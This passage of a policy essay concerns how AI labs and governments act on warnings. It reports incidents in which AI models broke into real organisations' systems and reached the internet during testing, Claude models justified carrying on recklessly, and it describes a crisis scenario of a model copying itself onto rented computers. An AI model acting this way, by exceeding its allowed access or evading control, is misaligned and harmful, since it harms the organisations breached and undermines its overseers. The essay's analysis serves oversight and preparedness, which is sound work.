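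Anthropic also revised its account of its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests, and called them closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. They also found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed. Testing before release had not led the company to expect misbehaviour this severe.

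CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar intrusions by models from two other developers.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did |
|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI locks away the main model behind the break-in, delays training runs and restricts internet access |
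| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models after another one gains limited internet access |
| 9 October | Anthropic suspends live internet access in all its internal evaluations |

Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) describes the August pause, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the September one. OpenAI now runs its frontier training with no live internet access. Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and explained its suspension in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

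Two companies restrained themselves before anyone had suffered serious harm, which counts against the strongest claim, that no warning shot will work. But these measures were easy to take, because the companies needed no one's permission and could reverse them later. The pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI's first round of restrictions failed to stop another model from getting online in September.

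Disconnecting the models does not change what they tend to do when they find a way out. Anthropic recreated part of one incident and found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models behaved this way about 30 percent of the time. That is an improvement, but the researchers were unsure how well a simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet.

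OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", as did the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2026) asked policymakers to fund alignment research, manage the risks of models that companies use internally, improve the flow of information and expand the federal government's testing centre. But The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complained in August that barely anyone had treated the break-in as a scandal.

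The outcome fits the pattern from earlier disasters fairly well. The cause was clear and a simple remedy was available, so the companies acted. Little harm reached the public, and governments had no suitable international body, so no treaty followed. However, one summer is too little evidence to confirm a theory, and the labs may have been worried mainly about lawsuits.

### From "hoax" to task force

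The US government had begun to act before the Hugging Face incident. In May 2026, President Donald Trump was about to sign an order asking companies to submit new models for government review before release. He dropped it hours before the ceremony because he feared it would hold back the industry, then signed a similar order with a shorter review, as Easterly recounted in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (2026).

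The summer's incidents did not immediately change President Trump's mind. On 14 September, two months after the break-in, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

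In early November Trump accepted the idea of "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

These statements don't necessarily conflict. A task force costs little and restricts nobody, so a president can set one up while still doubting the danger or fearing China more. Trump announced the task force three days after OpenAI's September pause ended, but the timing alone doesn't show that the pause persuaded anyone. The change may still matter because officials who report to a task force have a reason to question the labs, though it will matter much less if nobody can order action when the answers are bad.

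### Can an exercise stand in for proof?

If leaders find it hard to act on a danger they have not experienced, a tabletop exercise can simulate the experience. Participants play officials and executives in an invented crisis and decide what to do as the facts change.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises while preparing its warning scale for loss of control, because members of its working group suspected that policymakers knew little about the subject. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about what loss of control would involve. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the players later did anything differently.

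A longer-running game, Intelligence Rising, has players act as governments and technology companies racing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally, and players running governments usually reacted late. When one bloc was about to win the race, the losing side often used military force to stop it. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate.

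The designers built the game around a race, so it is unsurprising that players raced, and these results should not be treated as forecasts. The findings are also based on the recollections of three senior facilitators who co-wrote the paper, although an independent expert led the sessions that collected their views. The designers wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, but as of 2024 they had not yet published their evaluation of its effect on participants. Greater concern among later players would be weak evidence that the game had raised it, because the facilitators noticed that people were arriving with more knowledge of AI risk than before.

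Other exercises suggest that organisations tend not to follow through on the lessons. In 2016 Britain rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and the organisers concluded that the country was not ready for one. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had still not finished carrying out many of their recommendations. Anyone who runs an AI exercise could check for this by asking six months later which plans, budgets or legal powers have changed.

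Crisis exercises are better at exposing gaps in a government's preparedness than at proving anything about a model. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials would have to work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what law would let them shut it down. If none of the participants has the power to order a shutdown, the exercise has revealed a real weakness, even though nobody has shown that a model can escape in this way.

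Mengesha and colleagues also suggest choosing preparations that would help in many different crises, so that ministers needn't first agree on which crisis is likely. In a pilot, they compared government capabilities across scenarios involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. The ability to mobilise institutions quickly and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each, so the ranking is only illustrative. The approach is still attractive because a sceptical minister who refuses to plan for a rogue model may agree to set up an emergency contact list.

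### Triggers agreed in advance

A lab can also make what researchers call an if-then commitment, deciding before a test how it will respond to the result. For example, a lab might promise that its head of security will restrict access to a model if the model passes a certain biology test, or if evaluators can't show by 1 March that it would fail. The second condition covers an inconclusive result.

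Decision-makers have less to settle when a warning arrives if they have already agreed what will trigger a response and who will carry it out. In the summer of 2001, officials understood the general warning about al-Qaeda but had not agreed how to respond.

AI companies have acted on triggers at least three times without proof that the danger was real.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
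|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks | The pace of the company's own research |
| What remained unproved | That the model could significantly help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction | That the model could significantly help a novice cause severe biological harm | That AI had already sped up research enough to meet the threshold |
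| Reason for acting | The company could not rule the danger out | Caution, without definitive evidence | What it expected of future models, and its overall rate of progress |
| What the company did | Released the model with stronger protection against misuse and theft | Gave the model its "High" biological rating, added safeguards and released it | Declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold |

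In the first case, Anthropic's forecast of February 2025 came at about the right time, giving staff three months to prepare the stricter safeguards. If they had started only when the test results came in, executives would probably have had to choose between delaying the launch and launching without the safeguards.

Both 2025 decisions let the company launch its product. Safeguards cost money and block some legitimate requests, but they cost far less than cancelling a model. The two cases show that companies will take moderate precautions on weak evidence, but not whether they would give up a major release on the same evidence.

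The 2026 decision is different because the threshold covered expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic relied on the expectation in its amended S-1 securities filing (2026), published on 10 November. Including expected acceleration is sensible when a danger could grow quickly, since a lab that waited to observe the full speed-up might have little time left to respond. Anthropic also had reason to be frank because METR had published its evidence on the acceleration five days before the filing, and because a company about to sell shares can face lawsuits if it plays down a risk. The declaration will prove useful only if it leads Anthropic to do something it would otherwise have avoided.

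However, a company can rewrite its own triggers. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders, according to the company's record of policy changes.

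Some changes to thresholds are reasonable. A lab that wrote its thresholds in 2023 was guessing about models that did not yet exist, and keeping a test now known to be useless would make little sense. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment, especially when it comes just before a launch. Mengesha and colleagues add that published thresholds differ between developers and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a company has crossed one. They think commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless governments verify and enforce companies' promises.

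California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but they can still make the change. A lab could make its promises more credible by applying a weaker trigger only to models whose training starts after the change. The lab could still revise its rules as it learned from experience, but it couldn't loosen one to release a product that was almost ready.

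### A weekly council on AI risks

Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, has proposed a council to make the government respond. Technical leaders from the AI labs would meet every week with senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese and freely downloadable models (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Oman Observer, August 2026).

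The council would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals was, and what the government should do now if it were true. Each week it would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in its knowledge and its recommendations. The assessment would go to a single senior White House official with the authority to order more government testing, convene an emergency response and alert the president to the gravest risks.

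The best part of the plan is that one named person would have to respond, which the former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst in The Cipher Brief also proposed. Easterly thinks the council would need no new agency or law. She points to a group she ran at CISA in which competing technology companies shared information about threats, though she admits it was imperfect and hard work.

The lack of a new law is also a weakness, because companies would decide what to bring to the meeting. A lab might hold back an incident that would embarrass it or help a rival, and often it would not know what to report. When OpenAI's team noticed the agents' activity in late May, the leaders handling the July outage never learned of its significance, so they could hardly have told a council about it. A weekly meeting would be more useful if labs had to report defined kinds of incident, such as any unauthorised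 internet access, whether or not anyone thought it important.

Kent would have worried about who the members are. The labs would be helping to assess their own products and their competitors', and they might find the freely downloadable models that undercut their prices especially alarming. Over months of weekly meetings, officials and lab scientists could also come to share assumptions, as the Soviet experts did in 1962. Easterly's list of members omits independent evaluators, who could challenge both groups.

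A council that looks for the most dangerous plausible scenario every week will raise mostly false alarms. That is acceptable if it also estimates how likely each scenario is and usually recommends a small step, such as another test. Without those estimates, the official would soon have many frightening scenarios and no way to choose between them. A weekly assessment can also become routine paperwork, particularly if the official never has to answer it in writing.

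The council's influence would depend on the president. The responsible official could order tests, but Easterly's plan does not give the official any stated power to stop a release, and a president who opposes strong regulation may not want to grant that power. The next president could abolish the council. Because the assessments would be classified, the public would struggle to tell whether the council had missed a danger or the White House had ignored its advice.

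Trump's task force, announced six weeks after the article, has one feature that Easterly wanted, a named official in charge. But that official, Clayton, also runs the intelligence agencies, whose analysts would write many of the warnings. Having the same person oversee the warning and the response would bring them close enough to satisfy Kendall, and it would give Congress good reason to ask for a second opinion.

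## What would a good warning look like?

American intelligence agencies have official standards for written warnings to decision-makers. Congress first required them in 2004, after the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons.

### The official standards

The law originally set four standards, and there are now nine (Bishop 2024, *Benchmarking Best Practices*). They appear in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which contains the American probability scale. In it, ODNI also tells analysts to be objective, keep politics out of their judgements, deliver their work in time for readers to act, and use all available information.

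| Standard | What analysts must do | What an AI evaluator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe how good the sources and methods are, including possible bias | Report how often the test misses the capability |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood and the confidence, and explain the causes of doubt | Say whether the doubt comes from a weak test or from disagreement among experts |
| Distinctions | Keep evidence, assumptions and judgements apart, and say what follows if a key assumption is wrong | Separate the model's score from the assumption that it was trying its best |
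| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations, especially when an unlikely event would do great harm | Consider whether a low score reflects inability, poor prompting or concealment |
| Relevance | Address the reader's concerns and opportunities to act | Connect the result to the release date |
| Argument | Put the main message first and acknowledge contrary evidence | Open with the danger, not the history of the testing |
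| Consistency | Explain what has changed since the last report, without stock phrases, and tell readers about significant disagreements | Give the old estimate beside the new one |
| Accuracy | Judge as accurately as possible, and do not dodge hard judgements for fear of being wrong | Give a probability, even a rough one |
| Visuals | Use charts or tables where they are clearer than words | Plot the scores of successive models |

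Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) agreed that the ideas behind the standards also apply in private companies. The standards' future in government is less certain. Myre (2026) reports in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* that critics say President Trump is dismantling much of what grew out of the reforms after 2001.

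### Do the standards work?

ODNI grades a random sample of reports every year to check whether analysts follow the standards. Two graders separately score each report from 0 to 3 on each standard and then agree on a result, which a third person reviews (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). Bishop writes that scores have steadily improved, and that the standards raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". Scores may have improved because the analysis got better, or only because analysts learned what graders reward.

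The grades are also less objective than they look. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, trained 15 people with essay-marking experience to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single grader's scores reached only 0.37, which counts as poor, while the average of three graders reached 0.61 and that of all fifteen reached 0.90. Some graders complained that they were ticking boxes. One said a report could get a "fair" mark for stating a probability with no explanation, but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. These graders were new to intelligence work, and experienced ones might agree more, although real reports are also harder to judge.

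It is still unknown whether following the standards makes analysts more accurate. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply it consistently, that it captures good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. The grading experiment supports the first assumption for groups of three or more. The second has a little support, because grades based on the standards broadly matched the opinions of a research team's own experts. But nobody has an independent measure of a report's quality to check the grades against, as van Gelder noted in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (2019).

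ODNI does not routinely grade reports for accuracy because accuracy is hard to judge. Riehle describes one review in which ODNI did examine it, using reports from fiscal year 2015. About 87 percent of the intelligence community's forecasts were found accurate, compared with about 56 percent of those from naval intelligence. However, the reviewers classed 45 percent of all judgements as "unclear". The review did not show whether reports that followed the standards more closely were more accurate.

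The closest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments. Karvetski et al. (2026) used language models to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in the written explanations for more than 55,000 forecasts, and found that the patterns predicted which forecasts were accurate. This is encouraging, but good forecasters may simply write better explanations, so copying the patterns might not make a poor forecaster more accurate.

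An accurate, well-written report can also fail to influence policy. In October 1990 an American intelligence estimate predicted that Yugoslavia would break up within a year and that severe ethnic violence would follow. It was right, but it had little effect on policy. Officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia. The estimate also offered them no course of action, because it concluded that the United States and its allies could do little to hold the country together.

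A lab therefore has good reason to adopt the standards to make its warnings clearer and easier to check, but they don't guarantee that the warnings will be correct. An editor should look for the worst fault in a warning rather than add up its marks on each standard. Van Gelder points out that a report with a terrible error of logic could still earn a high total.

### A weak memo

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Monday 22 March. The figures are those of the earlier invented example: after one negative test, there is about a 10 percent chance that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a delay is worth its cost above 4 percent. On 1 March the head of evaluations sends the chief executive this memo:

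> Subject: Update on biological evaluations
>
> After extensive testing, we cannot rule out that the new model provides significant uplift to malicious actors, and we think uplift is more likely than for previous models. Members of the team have raised concerns. The model did not exceed our threshold on the protocol test, which is reassuring, although views differ on how to interpret this. Evaluation methods are still developing, we may not have elicited the model's full capabilities, and our results may not reflect real-world conditions. Performance on proxies also does not necessarily translate into operational capability. We will continue to monitor the model and share updates as appropriate.

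The chief executive could agree with all of the warning and release the model without realising that there was a decision to make. Every sentence in it could still be true, and a tired grader might give it fair marks for mentioning uncertainty and contrary evidence.

The subject line has the word "update" in it, so a busy reader may leave the message until after the release. The "extensive testing" was one test, and "cannot rule out" gives no probability. "Uplift" is evaluators' jargon for the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other sources. Nobody has told the chief executive how much uplift is "significant".

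The phrase "Concerns have been raised" leaves out who is worried and why. "More likely than for previous models" could mean a rise from 1 to 2 percent or from 10 to 50 percent. The Defense Intelligence Agency avoids this second problem by requiring its analysts to write "likely" instead of "more likely", according to War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*.

The four caveats in the second paragraph would apply to any model, and there is no indication of how much each one matters. The one caveat the chief executive needs, that the test fails to detect the capability four times in ten, is missing.

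"Which is reassuring" adds a judgement to a report of a test result. The result did lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 10, but that is still more than twice the threshold for a delay. "Views differ" hides a disagreement that could change the decision. The last sentence contains no request and protects only its author, who can claim to have given a warning if there is a disaster and can't be wrong if there isn't.

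### The memo rewritten

> We need a decision by Friday 5 March on biological risk from the new model, which we plan to release on 22 March. The model might be able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. We think this is very unlikely (about 10%), but a delay is worth its cost at anything above 4%. We have low confidence in our estimate because it rests on one test, which misses this ability four times in ten, and our experts' estimates range from 2% to 30%. We saw the model miss most of the errors we had planted in written laboratory protocols. We infer that it would also be a poor guide to real laboratory work, which we have not tested. Our senior virologist puts the chance at 2% and would not delay the release, because earlier models gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. A better test by an outside team would lower our estimate to about 2% if negative and raise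 it to about 63% if positive. I recommend ordering that test now and delaying only if it is positive. This option costs $5 million, and the test will probably clear the model. The alternatives are to delay now and build safeguards, for $200 million, or to release on schedule with closer monitoring, for $5 million, which would prevent only a tenth of the expected harm.

On its own, "very unlikely" would sound like a reason to stop reading, so the number and the threshold come straight after it.

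The first option is best because the outside team can finish before the release date. Using the earlier figures for the test, this option is worth about $350 million on average after costs, compared with about $275 million for delaying immediately. The chief executive also doesn't have to decide who is right, because the test would be worth its price even if the virologist's figure of 2 percent were correct. The memo prepares the chief executive for a negative result as well.

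American intelligence agencies do not recommend policies, so their analysts would leave out the last line. An evaluator inside a company can recommend an option, but should settle on the estimate before choosing one. Someone who first decides to push for a delay may be tempted to find a probability that justifies it.

### A version for a minister

The chief executive orders the test. The lab now has to tell a minister who has no scientific training and can't see the test data.

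> We need your decision by Friday 12 March on a possible biological risk from a new AI model. The model, which we plan to release on 22 March, might be able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. We think this is very unlikely (about 10%), but that is still high for something that could kill many people. The 10% is the chance that the model could give such help, not the chance of an attack. We have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on one test, which misses this ability four times in ten, and our experts' estimates range from 2% to 30%. The model was bad at finding mistakes in written laboratory instructions, but we do not know how well it would guide someone through the work itself. Our senior virologist puts the chance at 2% and would not delay the release, because earlier models gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. We make money by releasing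 models, so you should not have to rely on our word. We cannot send you the test data, because they might help someone make a weapon, but the government's own AI testers can inspect them at our offices. An outside team will report to us by 19 March, and we will delay the release if it finds the ability. You could send two government testers to check our work for a week. You could also ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly from 22 March, which would cost about $2 million. Or you could wait for the outside team's result, which costs nothing now but leaves you one weekend to prepare.

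A minister has different powers from a chief executive, so the options are different. The 4 percent threshold no longer applies because it was based on the lab's costs, and the minister's precautions cost much less. The minister also needs to be told what the lab stands to gain, which the chief executive already knew, and who else can check the evidence, which the chief executive could find out by asking.

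Both versions use identical sentences for the likelihood, the confidence and the virologist's dissent. Copying these sentences is the easiest way to keep them consistent when different people edit the two versions. A lab may want to sound calmer to a minister who could regulate it, or more alarmed to one who might not be listening. Either change would leave two decision-makers preparing for different dangers, and if both documents became public, people would have good reason to distrust the lab's next warning.

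### After a new test

The outside team finishes on 18 March. It has trained the model to perform as well as it can and given it better tools, and the model has still failed. The head of evaluations writes to the chief executive the next day:

> Subject: Biological risk: our estimate has fallen from 10% to 2%
>
> On 1 March we wrote that the new model was very unlikely (about 10%) to be able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. We now think there is almost no chance of this (about 2%), because the outside team's test, which misses the ability one time in five, was negative. Our confidence has risen from low to moderate because this second team used different methods. Neither team tested real laboratory work, and if both tests missed the ability for the same reason, the chance would still be about 10%. Our head of biosecurity has lowered his estimate from 30% to 8% and would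 still delay the release. The senior virologist now says less than 1%. We recommend releasing the model on 22 March with closer monitoring, for $5 million. We will reopen the question if we see the model correcting users' laboratory mistakes that it missed in our tests.

The new figure comes from the same kind of count as the old one. Out of 1,000 such models, 80 with the capability and 760 without it would pass the first test. The second test would also clear 16 of the 80 and 722 of the 760, so the chance that a model cleared by both tests has the capability is 16 ÷ 738, or about 2.2 percent. If the second test had been positive, the chance would have been 64 ÷ 102, or about 63 percent, which is enough to justify a delay but not cancellation.

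On 1 March the chief executive most needed to hear from the virologist, who thought the danger was too small to justify a delay. The recommendation is now to release the model, so the strongest objection comes from the head of biosecurity, whose estimate of 8 percent is still above the threshold.

ODNI asks analysts to say whether new information or different reasoning changed their judgement. If the evaluators had lowered their estimate because they found a mistake in their first calculation, they should have admitted that instead of crediting the new test. They should also send the minister a version of the note, or DNA companies may keep making expensive checks because of an estimate the lab has abandoned.

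### Which features have evidence behind them?

| Feature | Main basis | The evidence or custom |
|---|---|---|
| A number beside the word | Experiments | Readers' estimates came much closer to the intended probability |
| The probability as well as the advice | Experiments | In games about warnings, players made better choices when the right one went against their habits |
| The main point first | Case history | Before the shuttle Columbia was lost, engineers put a crucial fact in small type near the bottom of a slide |
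| What the lab saw, apart from what it infers | Case history | Editors of the public estimate on Iraq cut phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read as facts |
| The contrary view, with its reasons | Case history | The same editors left out that the government's own centrifuge experts doubted the purpose of Iraq's tubes |
| A decision, a date and options | Case histories | Officials accepted the general warning in 2001 without deciding what to do; the Yugoslav estimate offered them nothing to do |
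| The lab's own interests | Case histories | Research on conflict warnings found that officials look for what the warner stands to gain |
| Confidence in its own sentence | Custom | Experiments show that readers confuse confidence with likelihood, but the separate sentence is an official rule |
| What would change the estimate | Custom | Heuer and ODNI both recommend it |
| The old estimate beside the new one | Custom | ODNI requires analysts to explain changes; experiments show that people misremember their earlier estimates |
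| A length of about 200 words | Custom | Busy people prefer short memos |

The case histories are weaker support than the experiments because they come mostly from famous failures. A lab could easily test the whole format by giving the weak memo to half of its managers and the rewritten one to the other half, then asking each manager how likely the danger was and what they would do by Friday.
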